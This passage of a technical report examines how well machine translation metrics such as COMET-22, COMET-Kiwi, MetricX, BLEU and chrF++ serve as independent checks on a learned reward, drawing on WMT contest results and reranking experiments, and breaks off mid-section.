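| MetricX-24 | Google | mT5-XXL | direct assessments, then MQM added | optional |
| MetricX-25 | Google | Gemma 3 12B | direct assessments 2015–2023, MQM 2020–2023 | optional |
| BLEURT-20 | Google | RemBERT | WMT direct assessments | required |
| BERTScore | Cornell University and ASAPP | BERT, XLM-R or another | none | required |

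Every trained metric in the table learned from WMT ratings, mostly from the same years. Google's metrics use a different pretrained network from Unbabel's but learned from many of the same human judgements. BERTScore is not trained on ratings, but it shares an encoder with COMET-22 if it runs on XLM-R.

A metric with a new name may still be built from an older one. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) presents two versions of a metric called COMTAIL-DA. One starts from XLM-R. The other continues training COMET-22 on new ratings, so it keeps whatever COMET-22 had learned, apart from what those ratings corrected.

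### Whether COMET-22 can check a COMET-Kiwi reward

Developers often use COMET-22 to evaluate systems they trained with COMET-Kiwi as the reward, but the two metrics have much in common. Unbabel built both with the same software and trained both to predict direct assessments by minimizing squared error. According to Unbabel, the ratings used to train COMET-Kiwi cover every WMT year used for COMET-22.

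The encoders are also related, because Microsoft started InfoXLM from the weights of XLM-R and continued the pretraining, partly on translated sentence pairs. Both encoders have 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and Unbabel lists the same covered languages for the two metrics.

The main difference is that COMET-22 uses a reference translation and the reward, COMET-Kiwi, does not. A system therefore cannot learn from the reward to imitate the particular human translation in the test set. If COMET-Kiwi overrates a fluent sentence that leaves out part of the source, COMET-22 may still detect the omission by using the reference. But the reference does not remove errors that come from the encoder or the ratings. If raters tended to favour a formal style, both metrics may have learned to do so, and a shift towards that style could raise both scores.

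Pombal and colleagues measured how closely the metrics agree on the 2023 English–Chinese test set, using the released versions of COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi. They calculated each correlation among translations of the same source, then averaged over sources.

| Metric | Correlation with COMET-22 | Correlation with COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | – | 0.560 |
| BLEURT | 0.752 | 0.471 |
| MetricX-23 with reference | 0.692 | 0.520 |
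| xCOMET with reference | 0.623 | 0.539 |
| chrF | 0.673 | 0.350 |
| BLEU | 0.665 | 0.338 |
| MetricX-23 without reference | 0.470 | 0.616 |
| xCOMET without reference | 0.409 | 0.496 |

COMET-22 agrees more closely with chrF, which only counts character sequences, than with COMET-Kiwi. Using the same reference seems to matter more for agreement than having the same developer. The xCOMET results support this, since its scores with and without a reference correlate at only 0.651 even though they come from the same network. Still, COMET-22 is the reference-based metric in the table that agrees most closely with COMET-Kiwi, with xCOMET just behind.

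If quality alone explained the correlation of 0.56 between COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi, each metric would have to correlate with true quality at about 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. In the tests on 2021 news, the single COMET-22 model and a similar COMET-Kiwi model each correlated with MQM ratings at about 0.38. The comparison is rough, because noise in human ratings lowers such figures and these come from other languages and another year, but it suggests that the two metrics share a substantial amount of error.

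Another experiment by Pombal and colleagues shows how hard that error is to detect in practice. They trained small translation models on data that different QE metrics had selected. In all four language directions, the model trained on COMET-Kiwi's selection got the highest COMET-22 score, as one would expect if COMET-22 were biased towards the selections of a related metric. But it also got the highest chrF and BLEU scores, so the selected data may simply have been better. COMET-22 scores alone could not have distinguished bias from better data.

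COMET-22 is therefore a partly independent check on a COMET-Kiwi reward. If both scores rise, quality may well have improved, but COMET-22 probably overstates the improvement. If only COMET-Kiwi rises, that is stronger evidence of a problem, because the shared error should have pushed COMET-22 up as well. COMET-22 is a better check on the released InfoXLM version of COMET-Kiwi than on the XL and XXL versions, whose encoders come from the same series as its own. It is a doubtful choice when BLEURT is the reward, because of the correlation of 0.75.

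MetricX-25 has a different encoder from COMET-Kiwi, which should make it more independent of that reward, although it learned from many of the same ratings. For a developer checking a QE reward, supplying the reference is important mainly because it gives MetricX-25 information that the reward did not have. The reference adds little accuracy. On three MQM test sets, Juraska and colleagues found that it raised MetricX-25's segment-level accuracy by 0.6 points for English–German and 1.1 for Japanese–Chinese, and lowered it by 0.2 for English–Spanish.

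### Wrong numbers and names

COMET's best-known weakness concerns numbers and names. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) ran MBR decoding with 100 candidates per source, using several metrics in turn. In one case, COMET selected a translation that gave the year a musician named Green left his band as 1980 instead of 1970. In another, it selected one that misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene".

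Amrhein and Sennrich then counted the wrong numbers in German–English and English–German translations. They found that 4.6% of numbers were wrong when chrF++ chose the translations, 7.2% with Unbabel's 2020 model and 16.6% with a 2021 model trained on MQM ratings. Retraining the 2020 model with artificial examples of such errors helped but did not fully solve the problem. COMET's design probably contributes to it, because COMET averages a long sentence into a single vector, and one wrong digit changes that average very little.

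In 2022, Rei and colleagues tested the newer COMET-22 ensemble by pairing a translation that was very close to the reference except for an error with a correct translation that was worded differently. The metric passed if it scored the correct translation higher. The ensemble passed more than 65% of the time for errors in numbers and more than 86% for errors in names, and did much better than BLEURT and the earlier COMET models. But the single model trained on direct assessments, the type that Unbabel released, had the worst overall results of the ensemble's parts.

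COMET-Kiwi outperformed the COMET-22 ensemble on this test. Rei and colleagues suggest that when a reference is available, a model relies on overlap in wording and can miss a small but serious change. BLEU, which depends entirely on such overlap, had near-zero accuracy. This is consistent with the good results for chrF++ in the earlier experiment, because the wrong translations there were ordinary system outputs, not near-copies of the reference.

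COMET-22 adds little to a COMET-Kiwi reward for catching errors in numbers and names, because COMET-Kiwi is probably more sensitive to them. A simple program that compares the digits in the source and the translation checks numbers more directly. Amrhein and Sennrich used one, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, for instance when "3 pm" had correctly become "15:00".

### Wrong, missing and unsupported languages

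COMET-22 can give high scores to output in the wrong language, even when the reference is in the right one. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial system's translations of English texts into Russian, which scored 0.853. When they replaced these with the same system's Ukrainian translations, the score fell only to 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, higher than the 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source.

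The multilingual encoder is a likely cause, because it gives similar vectors to a German sentence and its English translation. This helps compare the translation with the source, but it also means that a translation with the correct meaning in the wrong language can score nearly as well as a correct one. COMET-Kiwi also has no reference to indicate the intended language. If training on COMET-Kiwi led a system to mix up two closely related languages, its COMET-22 score might drop only slightly.

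Empty output also receives a score, with a file of empty lines for English–German scoring 0.335 with COMET-22 and 0.315 with COMET-Kiwi. In eight of 550 German–English segments, COMET-Kiwi scored the empty line higher than the commercial system's translation. Neither network was likely trained on empty translations. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score to zero for empty output and for output that a language-identification program identifies as the wrong language. They also recommend calculating BLEU or chrF, which drop sharply in most such cases.

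Unbabel warns that COMET-22's results are unreliable for any language pair that includes a language its encoder doesn't cover, such as Bhojpuri, Maasai, Yoruba or Zulu. COMET-Kiwi covers the same languages as COMET-22, so a reward based on one and a check based on the other are unreliable for the same languages. MetricX-25 may do better on these languages because it is built on Gemma 3, which supports more than 140 languages, but the human ratings for MetricX-25 cover only about 50 language pairs.

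### Meaning and fluency

A translation can convey the source's meaning accurately (adequacy) without reading well (fluency), and vice versa. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) divided MQM errors into adequacy and fluency errors and ranked systems separately by each. The two rankings disagreed on 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the test set. A metric that gives a single score can agree with only one of the rankings on those pairs.

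| Score | Share of disputed pairs in which it agreed with the adequacy ranking |
|---|---|
| Full MQM score | 86% |
| COMET-Kiwi XXL | 78% |
| COMET-Kiwi-22 | 72% |
| BLEU and chrF | 71% |
| COMET-22 | 67% |
| MetricX-24 with reference | 64% |

The first row shows that this preference is not necessarily a fault. Systems in WMT contests differ more in adequacy than in fluency, so adequacy largely determines the full human score too.

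A second test by Shayegh and colleagues gives clearer evidence of an imbalance. They compared translations of the same source that had the same fluency score but different adequacy scores, and then did the reverse. COMET-22's score changed by 0.010 per MQM point of adequacy and 0.006 per MQM point of fluency. COMET-Kiwi's changed by 0.007 and 0.003. The MQM score itself weights adequacy and fluency points equally.

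Training on COMET-Kiwi thus penalizes awkward phrasing less than errors of meaning, and COMET-22 has a milder form of the same imbalance. If the translations became accurate but stilted, both scores could still rise. The other metrics in the table wouldn't reliably detect this either, because they all agree more often with the adequacy ranking. Developers who care about style need human readers or a measure designed for fluency.

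### Scores that change with software and settings

Two COMET-22 scores are comparable only if they come from the same set-up. Zouhar and colleagues scored one commercial system's English–Chinese translations with the same COMET-22 model in two versions of Unbabel's software. The score fell from 0.911 in the old version, 1.1.2, to 0.862 in the newer one, 2.2.2. For English–German, it rose from 0.796 to 0.837. These differences, four or five points on a 100-point scale, are larger than most improvements that developers report. The old version is easy to install by accident because it is the latest one that works with Python 3.7, an outdated version of the programming language.

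Numerical precision can also affect the scores. Running the model with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones made no meaningful difference and was faster on a GPU. With 8-bit numbers, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the share of system pairs ranked in the same order as in the human ranking fell from 88.5% to 38.5%. A developer who saw only the higher average might mistake it for better translations.

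Scores for different language pairs are not comparable, even in the same set-up. In the WMT ratings, the average direct assessment ranges from 51 to 91 out of 100 across language pairs, partly because the competing systems were better in some languages than in others. A metric trained on these ratings learns the differences. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German training examples and retrained the metric, the same German translations scored 0.790 instead of 0.770. This bias largely cancels out when a developer compares two systems on the same test set, but it makes claims such as "our system is better at German than at Chinese" unreliable.

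Many papers say only that they used "COMET", which could mean any of several models. To make reports clearer, Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, a tool that generates a short signature for the model and software configuration. A developer using COMET-22 as a check is safest scoring the old and new systems together, with the same model, software version and precision, rather than comparing a new score with one copied from an earlier paper.

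## BLEU, spBLEU and chrF++: how the n-gram metrics work

COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi were trained on many of the same human ratings, and their encoders have a common origin. N-gram metrics have no encoder and aren't trained on ratings, so they are largely independent of a learned reward. But they only count the word or character sequences (n-grams) that a translation shares with the reference, so a good translation can score far below a bad one.

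### How BLEU computes a score

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. It calculates precision for n-grams, which are sequences of n words, at each length from one to four. Precision is the share of the translation's n-grams that also appear in the reference. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and a system produces "the cat sat on a mat", precision is 5/6 for single words and 3/5 for two-word sequences.

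| Length | n-grams in the translation | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | the, cat, sat, on, a, mat | all except "a" | 5/6 |
| 2 words | the cat, cat sat, sat on, on a, a mat | the first three | 3/5 |
| 3 words | the cat sat, cat sat on, sat on a, on a mat | the first two | 2/4 |
| 4 words | the cat sat on, cat sat on a, sat on a mat | the first | 1/3 |

BLEU clips matches, meaning that it counts an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, the translation "the the the the the the" gets a single-word precision of 2/6, instead of the 6/6 it would get without clipping.

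The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty *BP*:

*BLEU* = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*BP* = 1 if *c* ≥ *r*, otherwise exp(1 − *r*/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of words in the translation and *r* the number in the reference. Both are six in the example, so there is no penalty. The four precisions multiply to 1/12, whose fourth root is 0.537. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100, which gives 53.7.

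BLEU includes a brevity penalty because precision doesn't account for missing words. Every n-gram in "the cat sat on" appears in the reference, so all four precisions are perfect. The translation has four words instead of six, so the penalty is exp(1 − 6/4), or about 0.61, and BLEU is 60.7. The truncated translation still scores seven points higher than the complete sentence with one wrong article.

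The geometric mean causes a different problem, because a single zero precision makes the whole score zero. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", then "a cat was sitting on the mat" is often an acceptable translation. Its precisions are 4/7, 2/6, 1/5 and 0/4, so its BLEU score is zero because no four-word sequence matches. "The cat sat on the hat", which is plainly wrong, scores 76.0.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for use with several references, so a translation can match the wording of any of them. WMT test sets usually have only one reference.

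### Corpus scores and smoothing

Corpus BLEU adds up the matches and the n-grams from all segments in a test set before dividing, so a segment with no four-word match no longer forces the score to zero. If a test set contained only the translations "the cat sat on a mat" and "a cat was sitting on the mat", with the same reference for both, the pooled precisions would be 9/13, 5/11, 3/9 and 1/7, and corpus BLEU would be 35.0.

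Scoring single segments requires smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers. By default, SacreBLEU, the standard software for n-gram metrics, counts the first zero as half a match. The paraphrase's four-word precision becomes 0.5/4, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 26.3.

Averaging the two segments' scores gives 26.9 without smoothing and 40.0 with it. So these two translations have three different BLEU scores, up to 13 points apart, and a paper could report any of them as "BLEU".

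The choice matters less for deciding which system is better. Alongside its translation contest, WMT runs a metrics contest, in which the organisers compare metrics with human ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, averaged segment scores in their main analysis, although they call this technically incorrect for BLEU and chrF. When they repeated the analysis with a simpler measure of agreement that did not need averaging, BLEU's agreement with the raters changed only from 0.770 to 0.767 and chrF's from 0.789 to 0.783.

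### How tokenisation changes a score

BLEU counts words, so the software must first split the text into words. This step, called tokenisation, can change the score even when the translation stays the same.

If a full stop is added to "the cat sat on a mat" and to its reference, BLEU depends on how the software splits the text. If it splits only at spaces, "mat." is one word and BLEU is still 53.7. If it separates the full stop, both sentences have seven tokens, the precisions become 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and BLEU falls to 48.9. Treating every letter of the original pair, without the full stop, as a token would raise the score to 70.0. Many published improvements are smaller than these differences.

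For years, researchers tokenised their test sets in their own ways and compared the resulting scores anyway. Matt Post released SacreBLEU in 2018 to stop this. The program takes ordinary text, does the tokenisation itself and prints a signature that records the settings. Lavie and colleagues give this one for BLEU:

`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|v:2.3.1`

Each segment had one reference, and matching was case-sensitive, so "The" and "the" did not match. With `eff:no`, BLEU used all four n-gram lengths even for segments with fewer than four words. The 13a tokeniser separates punctuation from words in European languages. `smooth:exp` is the smoothing just described, and the last item is the software version.

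Two BLEU scores are comparable only if they come from the same test set and their signatures match, apart from minor version differences. The signature does not record everything. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) calculated a system's spBLEU in the 2024 metrics contest by averaging its segment scores. A year later, Lavie and colleagues pooled the counts over the whole test set. That difference alone can move a score by several points, as the two cat sentences show.

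### spBLEU and languages without spaces

Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words. For example, the Chinese reference 那只猫坐在垫子上 ("that cat is sitting on the mat") and the translation 一只猫坐在垫子上 ("a cat is sitting on the mat") differ only in the first of eight characters. But the 13a tokeniser treats each sentence as a single word, so no words match and BLEU is 0.

SacreBLEU has a separate tokeniser for Chinese that makes every character a token. With it, the precisions are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, and BLEU is 84.1. For Japanese and Korean, the contest organisers used MeCab, a program that divides text into words using a dictionary. A BLEU score for Japanese therefore depends partly on how MeCab divides the text, and every other language without spaces would need its own tool.

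spBLEU uses one tokeniser for all languages. It splits text with a subword model that Meta's translation researchers built for FLORES-200, a test set in about 200 languages. The model contains a fixed list of pieces that are frequent in ordinary text. A common word usually stays whole, while a rare one breaks into parts. "Postponed" might become "post" and "poned", for example. BLEU's formula then applies to the pieces.

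Splitting words also gives partial credit for related forms, because "postponed" and "postponing" may share a piece. The credit depends on where the model splits words, and the model tends to use smaller pieces for languages with little text in its training data. spBLEU scores are therefore no more comparable across languages than BLEU scores are. In the 2025 metrics contest, spBLEU agreed with human raters on whole systems slightly better than BLEU did (0.784 versus 0.770).

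### How chrF and chrF++ compute a score

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015. It ignores spaces and counts sequences of one to six characters. It also uses recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the translation, so it needs no brevity penalty. For "the cat sat on a mat", with 15 letters against the reference's 17, the counts are:

| Length in characters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
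|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| n-grams in the translation | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| n-grams in the reference | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

Dividing the matches by the second row of counts gives six precisions, which average 0.744. Dividing them by the third gives six recalls, which average 0.642. The F-score combines the average precision *P* and the average recall *R*:

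*chrF* = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

With the usual β = 2, this is 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), a harmonic mean that gives recall four times the weight of precision. The result is 0.660, usually reported as 66.0.

Popović's chrF++, from 2017, adds single words and pairs of words to the six character lengths and averages over all eight. For this sentence, the word precisions are the same as in BLEU, 5/6 and 3/5, and the recalls happen to be equal to them. That brings chrF++ to 67.4. These are the scores for all the translations so far, plus one that repeats the whole reference:

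| Translation | BLEU | chrF | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on a mat | 53.7 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| a cat was sitting on the mat | 0 (26.3 smoothed) | 44.2 | 46.0 |
| the cat sat on the hat | 76.0 | 82.0 | 81.9 |
| the cat sat on | 60.7 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat | 41.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The paraphrase scores lowest on every metric, below the translation with the wrong animal accessory, the unfinished one and the repetitive one. Its chrF score is higher than its BLEU score because chrF does not require a four-word match, but it is still 19 points below that of the next-lowest translation.

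The last two rows show the effect of chrF's emphasis on recall. With precision and recall weighted equally, the unfinished sentence would score 73.4 on chrF. The extra weight on recall lowers this to 63.3, below the score of the complete sentence with one wrong article. But chrF penalizes extra text only lightly. Repeating the entire sentence lowers chrF by only 19 points, while BLEU, which is built on precision, falls by more than half. If a reward has led a system to add explanations or repeat itself, BLEU is more likely than chrF to show it. For detecting omissions, chrF is usually the better choice.

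### Rich word forms, Chinese and Japanese

In languages with many word endings, a system can choose the right word and still fail to match the reference exactly. Czech nouns have seven cases in both the singular and the plural, and German nouns have fewer but also change their endings. If the reference has "Häusern", the form of "houses" used after certain prepositions, and the system writes "Häuser", BLEU gives the word no credit. chrF matches six of the seven letters and most of the longer character sequences, so the word on its own scores 77.6, which seems about right for a correct word with the wrong ending.

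However, words can share most of their letters and still differ in meaning. If the reference is "möglich" (possible) and the system writes "unmöglich" (impossible), chrF gives the word 91.0, because nothing from the reference is missing and the two extra letters that reverse the meaning lower only precision. A metric that counts characters cannot distinguish a minor grammatical slip from a reversal of meaning, and in this case it penalizes the reversal less.

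chrF needs no tokeniser for Chinese, so it avoids BLEU's problem. The two Chinese sentences about the cat score 79.7 with chrF. But chrF++ also compares words, which it splits at spaces, so it treats each sentence as a single eight-character "word". These do not match, and the score drops to 68.3 only because Chinese has no spaces between words. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of flawed references, therefore uses chrF for Chinese and chrF++ for German and Korean. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) also uses chrF++ for Korean, which does have spaces.

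A six-character sequence is often a single word in English but can be half a sentence in Chinese, so the longest sequences match less often in Chinese. Many Japanese words also have more than one accepted spelling. "Cat" can be 猫 or ねこ, which have no characters in common, so a system loses points for a correct translation if the reference uses the other spelling.

### Why WMT used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai

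The organisers of the 2025 translation contest used chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri, spoken mainly in India, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, because nobody had established that the main metrics work for these languages. Kocmi and colleagues also found evidence of a problem when they measured how closely the metrics' scores for individual paragraphs agreed with one another in each language. Agreement was weakest in Bhojpuri, Maasai and Marathi.

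When learned metrics disagree this much, at least some of them must be unreliable, and it is hard to know which without human ratings. chrF++ needs only a reference translation, which was available for both Bhojpuri and Maasai. Marathi had no reference, so the organisers had to rank its systems with quality estimation despite the poor agreement.

Their choice is sensible, but there is little evidence on how well it worked. For Maasai, the best system averaged only 11.5 out of 100 in the human evaluation, and the raters' scores for the same translations correlated at just 0.17. Almost any ranking of the systems would be hard to confirm or refute with such ratings. The metrics contest did not test chrF on Maasai either, because the references arrived too late.

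Bhojpuri is more informative, since its raters agreed at 0.85. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify catastrophic translations, those with a human score below 10. They chose the best cut-off for each metric and calculated an F-score, which combines the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic. A second human rater scored 78%, COMET-Kiwi 58%, BLEU 39%, chrF 36% and COMET-22 30%. COMET-Kiwi was therefore better than chrF at this task, even though it does not officially cover Bhojpuri, but this does not show that it would have ranked the systems better.

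Many of the worst outputs in the contest were in the wrong language, dialect or script. Zouhar and colleagues recommended n-gram metrics for this problem because their scores usually drop sharply on such outputs. Yet for Serbian, where some systems used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, chrF reached only 17%, compared with 55% for COMET-Kiwi and 86% for the second rater. A low chrF score can come from either a disastrous translation or a free one, and a score cut-off cannot distinguish them. For Serbian, checking the alphabet is a more direct test.

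### Why n-gram metrics share little error with a learned reward

BLEU, chrF and chrF++ have no pretrained network or training ratings, the two main sources of the errors that learned metrics share. Their only settings are a few numbers researchers chose by hand, such as chrF's maximum n-gram length of six characters. spBLEU's subword model is trained on text, but not on rated translations.

If COMET-Kiwi overrates formal language, for example, more formal translations raise the reward, but they raise BLEU only if the formal wording also appears more often in the references. There is usually no reason to expect that.

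N-gram metrics can still overlap with the reward. In Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese data, chrF agreed much more closely with COMET-22, which also uses a reference, than with COMET-Kiwi. An n-gram metric is therefore likely to be a more independent check on a COMET-Kiwi reward than on a COMET-22 reward. It is not an independent check on a reward that already includes BLEU or chrF, as some do.

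The 2025 metrics contest provides more direct evidence. Some teams in the translation contest had tuned their systems to automatic metrics. Lavie and colleagues therefore calculated the metrics' agreement with the human ranking twice, once with all systems and once with only those very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned to a metric |
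|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-Kiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.764 |

Removing the tuned systems made COMET-22 considerably more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of the n-gram metrics. The lead of chrF over COMET-22 fell from 0.080 to 0.016. Most of that lead therefore came from the tuned systems, which had probably learned to score well on metrics like COMET.

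Removing the tuned systems did not improve the agreement of BLEU and chrF with the raters. It should have if the two metrics had badly underrated those systems for using different words from the reference. Either the penalty for different wording was small in this contest, or it affected tuned and untuned systems about equally.

BERTScore behaved like the n-gram metrics, even though in this contest it used XLM-R, the same pretrained network as COMET-22. MetricX-25 uses a different network but was trained on many of the same human ratings as COMET-22, and it improved when the tuned systems were removed. This suggests that the shared error comes more from the human ratings than from the pretrained network. That is uncertain, because teams may have tuned their systems to some version of MetricX directly, and the tuned systems differ from the others in more than their tuning.

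A metric with a familiar name can still have learned parts. For example, chrfS, which was included in the 2024 contest, combines the counts from chrF++ with sentence vectors from a neural network. Its overall agreement with raters was 0.606, compared with 0.608 for plain chrF, so the network made the metric less independent without improving its accuracy.

### How well n-gram metrics agree with human raters

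*Stop Using BLEU*, the results paper of the 2022 metrics contest, argues that neural metrics are more accurate and more robust. Tests by Rei and colleagues on news translations from 2021 support this, since BLEU picked the better of two systems barely more often than chance.

Two years later, little had changed. The table shows the overall results of the last three metrics contests. Each figure averages agreement on whole systems and on individual segments. The 2026 figures are as reprinted in *Hy-MT3*. Languages and methods differ from year to year, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

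| Metric | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best language-model judge | 0.711 | 0.698 | 0.830 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.736 |
| COMET-Kiwi-22 | 0.640 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
| BERTScore | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.677 |
| chrF | 0.608 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| spBLEU | 0.593 | 0.668 | 0.725 |
| BLEU | 0.589 | 0.657 | – |

The n-gram metrics did poorly in the 2024 results. Freitag and colleagues had included a control metric that uses only the translation, without the source or the reference. It can judge whether a text looks like the work of a good system but not whether the translation is correct, yet it scored 0.650, well ahead of chrF, which measures overlap with the reference.

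The order reversed in 2025, when chrF overtook COMET-22 and the control metric fell to 0.533. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They checked whether their new measure of agreement was responsible, but the older one gave nearly the same ranking. Their possible explanations are that the texts were deliberately difficult, the segments were longer and fewer, and the contest covered many more languages, with translations that varied more in quality.

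Longer segments probably make n-gram metrics more reliable. One synonym can eliminate most of the matches in a short sentence. In a 100-word paragraph, each translation contains many word choices, so chance matches and mismatches partly average out. Learned metrics, however, were trained mostly on single sentences, so whole paragraphs are less like their training data.

The organisers' choice of test material may also have helped chrF. To save money, they had people rate only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. The raters therefore mainly saw segments where the translations differed in ways chrF can detect. Lavie and colleagues do not list this among their explanations, and its effect is unknown.

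For a developer who wants to check a training run, the range of quality among the evaluated systems matters most. In 2024, raters judged only the submissions with the best automatic scores. In 2025, the organisers chose a broad mix and gave slight priority to small open models. Weak systems make errors that change many words, which reliably lowers BLEU and chrF. Two strong systems mostly differ in which of several correct wordings they choose, so most of the difference in their n-gram scores is unrelated to quality. Comparing a good system before and after reinforcement learning is closer to comparing two strong systems. The 2025 and 2026 results may therefore overstate how well n-gram metrics can check such training.

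Researchers judge chrF differently depending on which of these contests they cite. *REBEAL* correctly notes that better metrics beat it in 2024, but keeps it because it is still widely used. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* correctly counts it among the strongest metrics of 2025.

No metric performed well on individual segments in 2025. chrF correctly ranked two translations of the same source, or correctly scored them as equal, in 55.4% of cases, compared with 53.9% for COMET-22 and 48.9% for GPT-4.1. An n-gram score for one sentence is therefore not a sound reason to prefer one translation to another.

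### What a weak but independent check can do

The 2022 case against BLEU was about using it alone to decide which system is better. A metric used to check a learned reward can be useful even if it is much less accurate, as long as its errors are unrelated to the reward's and the test set is large.

In the worked model of shared error, true quality rose by 1.32 and a metric related to the reward rose by 1.98. An unrelated metric whose own error has a variance of 9 has a correlation of only 0.32 with quality, but it is still expected to rise by the correct amount, 1.32. With 1,000 segments, the random error in its measured difference between the old and new systems has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the result will usually lie between 1.04 and 1.60. The related metric has a standard deviation of only about 0.06, but its result is 50% too high, and a larger test set would not correct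 that.

N-gram metrics probably understate improvements because, unlike learned metrics, they penalise free wording. A rise in chrF++ after training on COMET-Kiwi is therefore good evidence that the system has improved, unless the output has simply become longer. A fall, such as the lower BLEU scores that Ramos and colleagues saw after reranking, is harder to interpret.

A weak metric can also reduce the number of human ratings a comparison needs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combined a small number of human ratings with automatic scores for many other segments. They used the segments with both kinds of score to estimate the metric's error and correct for its bias in the rest. They tested this on six language pairs from earlier contests, with 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. Adding BLEU gave narrower confidence intervals than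 the human ratings alone, though MetricX narrowed them much more.

Using a metric reduces the number of ratings needed to compare two systems. The share saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the raters' score differences for those systems. At a correlation of 0.3, a developer would need about 9% fewer ratings, and at 0.6 about 36% fewer. BLEU saves few ratings, but it takes almost no compute.

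## What reranking experiments show when human raters check the scores

When a system reranks its candidate translations with a learned metric, scores on other learned metrics usually rise and scores on n-gram metrics usually fall. Either result can mislead, because other learned metrics share errors with the one used for reranking, and n-gram metrics penalise unusual wording. Several research groups have therefore had people compare reranked translations with ordinary ones. Their findings differ, and much of the difference seems to come from how good the ordinary translations were and how the system produced them.

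### Reranking Gemini's translations

Kovacs and colleagues, at Google, ran a large test in 2024. They sampled 128 translations of each source sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a language model, and used many different metrics in turn to choose the winner. They then scored each set of winners with all the metrics. These are the average scores for greedy decoding and for MBR decoding with MetricX:

| Score | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX |
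|---|---|---|
| MetricX (predicted errors, lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.656 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| chrF++ | 54.2 | 46.9 |

The predicted errors fell by more than half. xCOMET-XXL rose by 3.2 points, and it might have seemed a reasonable check because it comes from a different company and uses a different pretrained network. COMET-22 fell slightly and chrF++ fell sharply.

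Human raters then used the MQM procedure to mark errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. They found no improvement over greedy decoding when a single metric had chosen the translation. The rise in xCOMET was therefore misleading, and the small change in COMET-22 was closest to what the raters found. One possible reason is that MetricX and xCOMET were trained on MQM ratings, while the released COMET-22 model was trained only on direct assessments.

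An ensemble of metrics did better than the single metrics. Each metric ranked the candidates, and the system kept the candidate with the best average rank. Raters preferred the result to greedy decoding (p < 0.001). Because the ratings could detect this improvement, noise is a less likely explanation for the failure of the single metrics. However, each translation had only one rater, so the ratings could still have missed a small gain.

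The worked model of shared error suggests why an ensemble helps. Choosing among 20 candidates with one metric raises quality by 1.32. Averaging many metrics from the same family removes their individual errors and increases the gain to 1.53. Adding metrics from outside the family should increase it further, if they are accurate enough.

The ensembles also kept most of their chrF++ score. An ensemble that included chrF++ and BLEU scored 54.1, but this is weak evidence of quality because chrF++ was part of what it optimised. An ensemble without n-gram metrics scored 52.8, and a two-stage version, which first used QE metrics to narrow the candidates to 32, scored 51.7. Both scores are well above the 46.9 for MetricX alone and the 45.9 for its QE version. An ensemble can therefore avoid a large fall in chrF++ without an n-gram metric. Perhaps a candidate ends up so far from the reference only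 by exploiting the peculiarities of one metric, and other learned metrics don't reward those peculiarities.

One result is hard to explain by metric family alone. When COMET-Kiwi-22 chose the translations, the COMET-22 score rose only from 85.2 to 85.4, although the two metrics share a developer and many training ratings, and their encoders are closely related. They may have less error in common than their design suggests. But COMET-22 also compares the translation with the reference, and reranking tends to move the wording away from it, so the shared error may have raised the score while the change in wording lowered it by nearly as much.

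### COMET reranking from English into Chinese

Experiments by Pombal and colleagues support the second explanation. They sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and used four metrics in turn for MBR decoding. These are some of the scores for English–Chinese:

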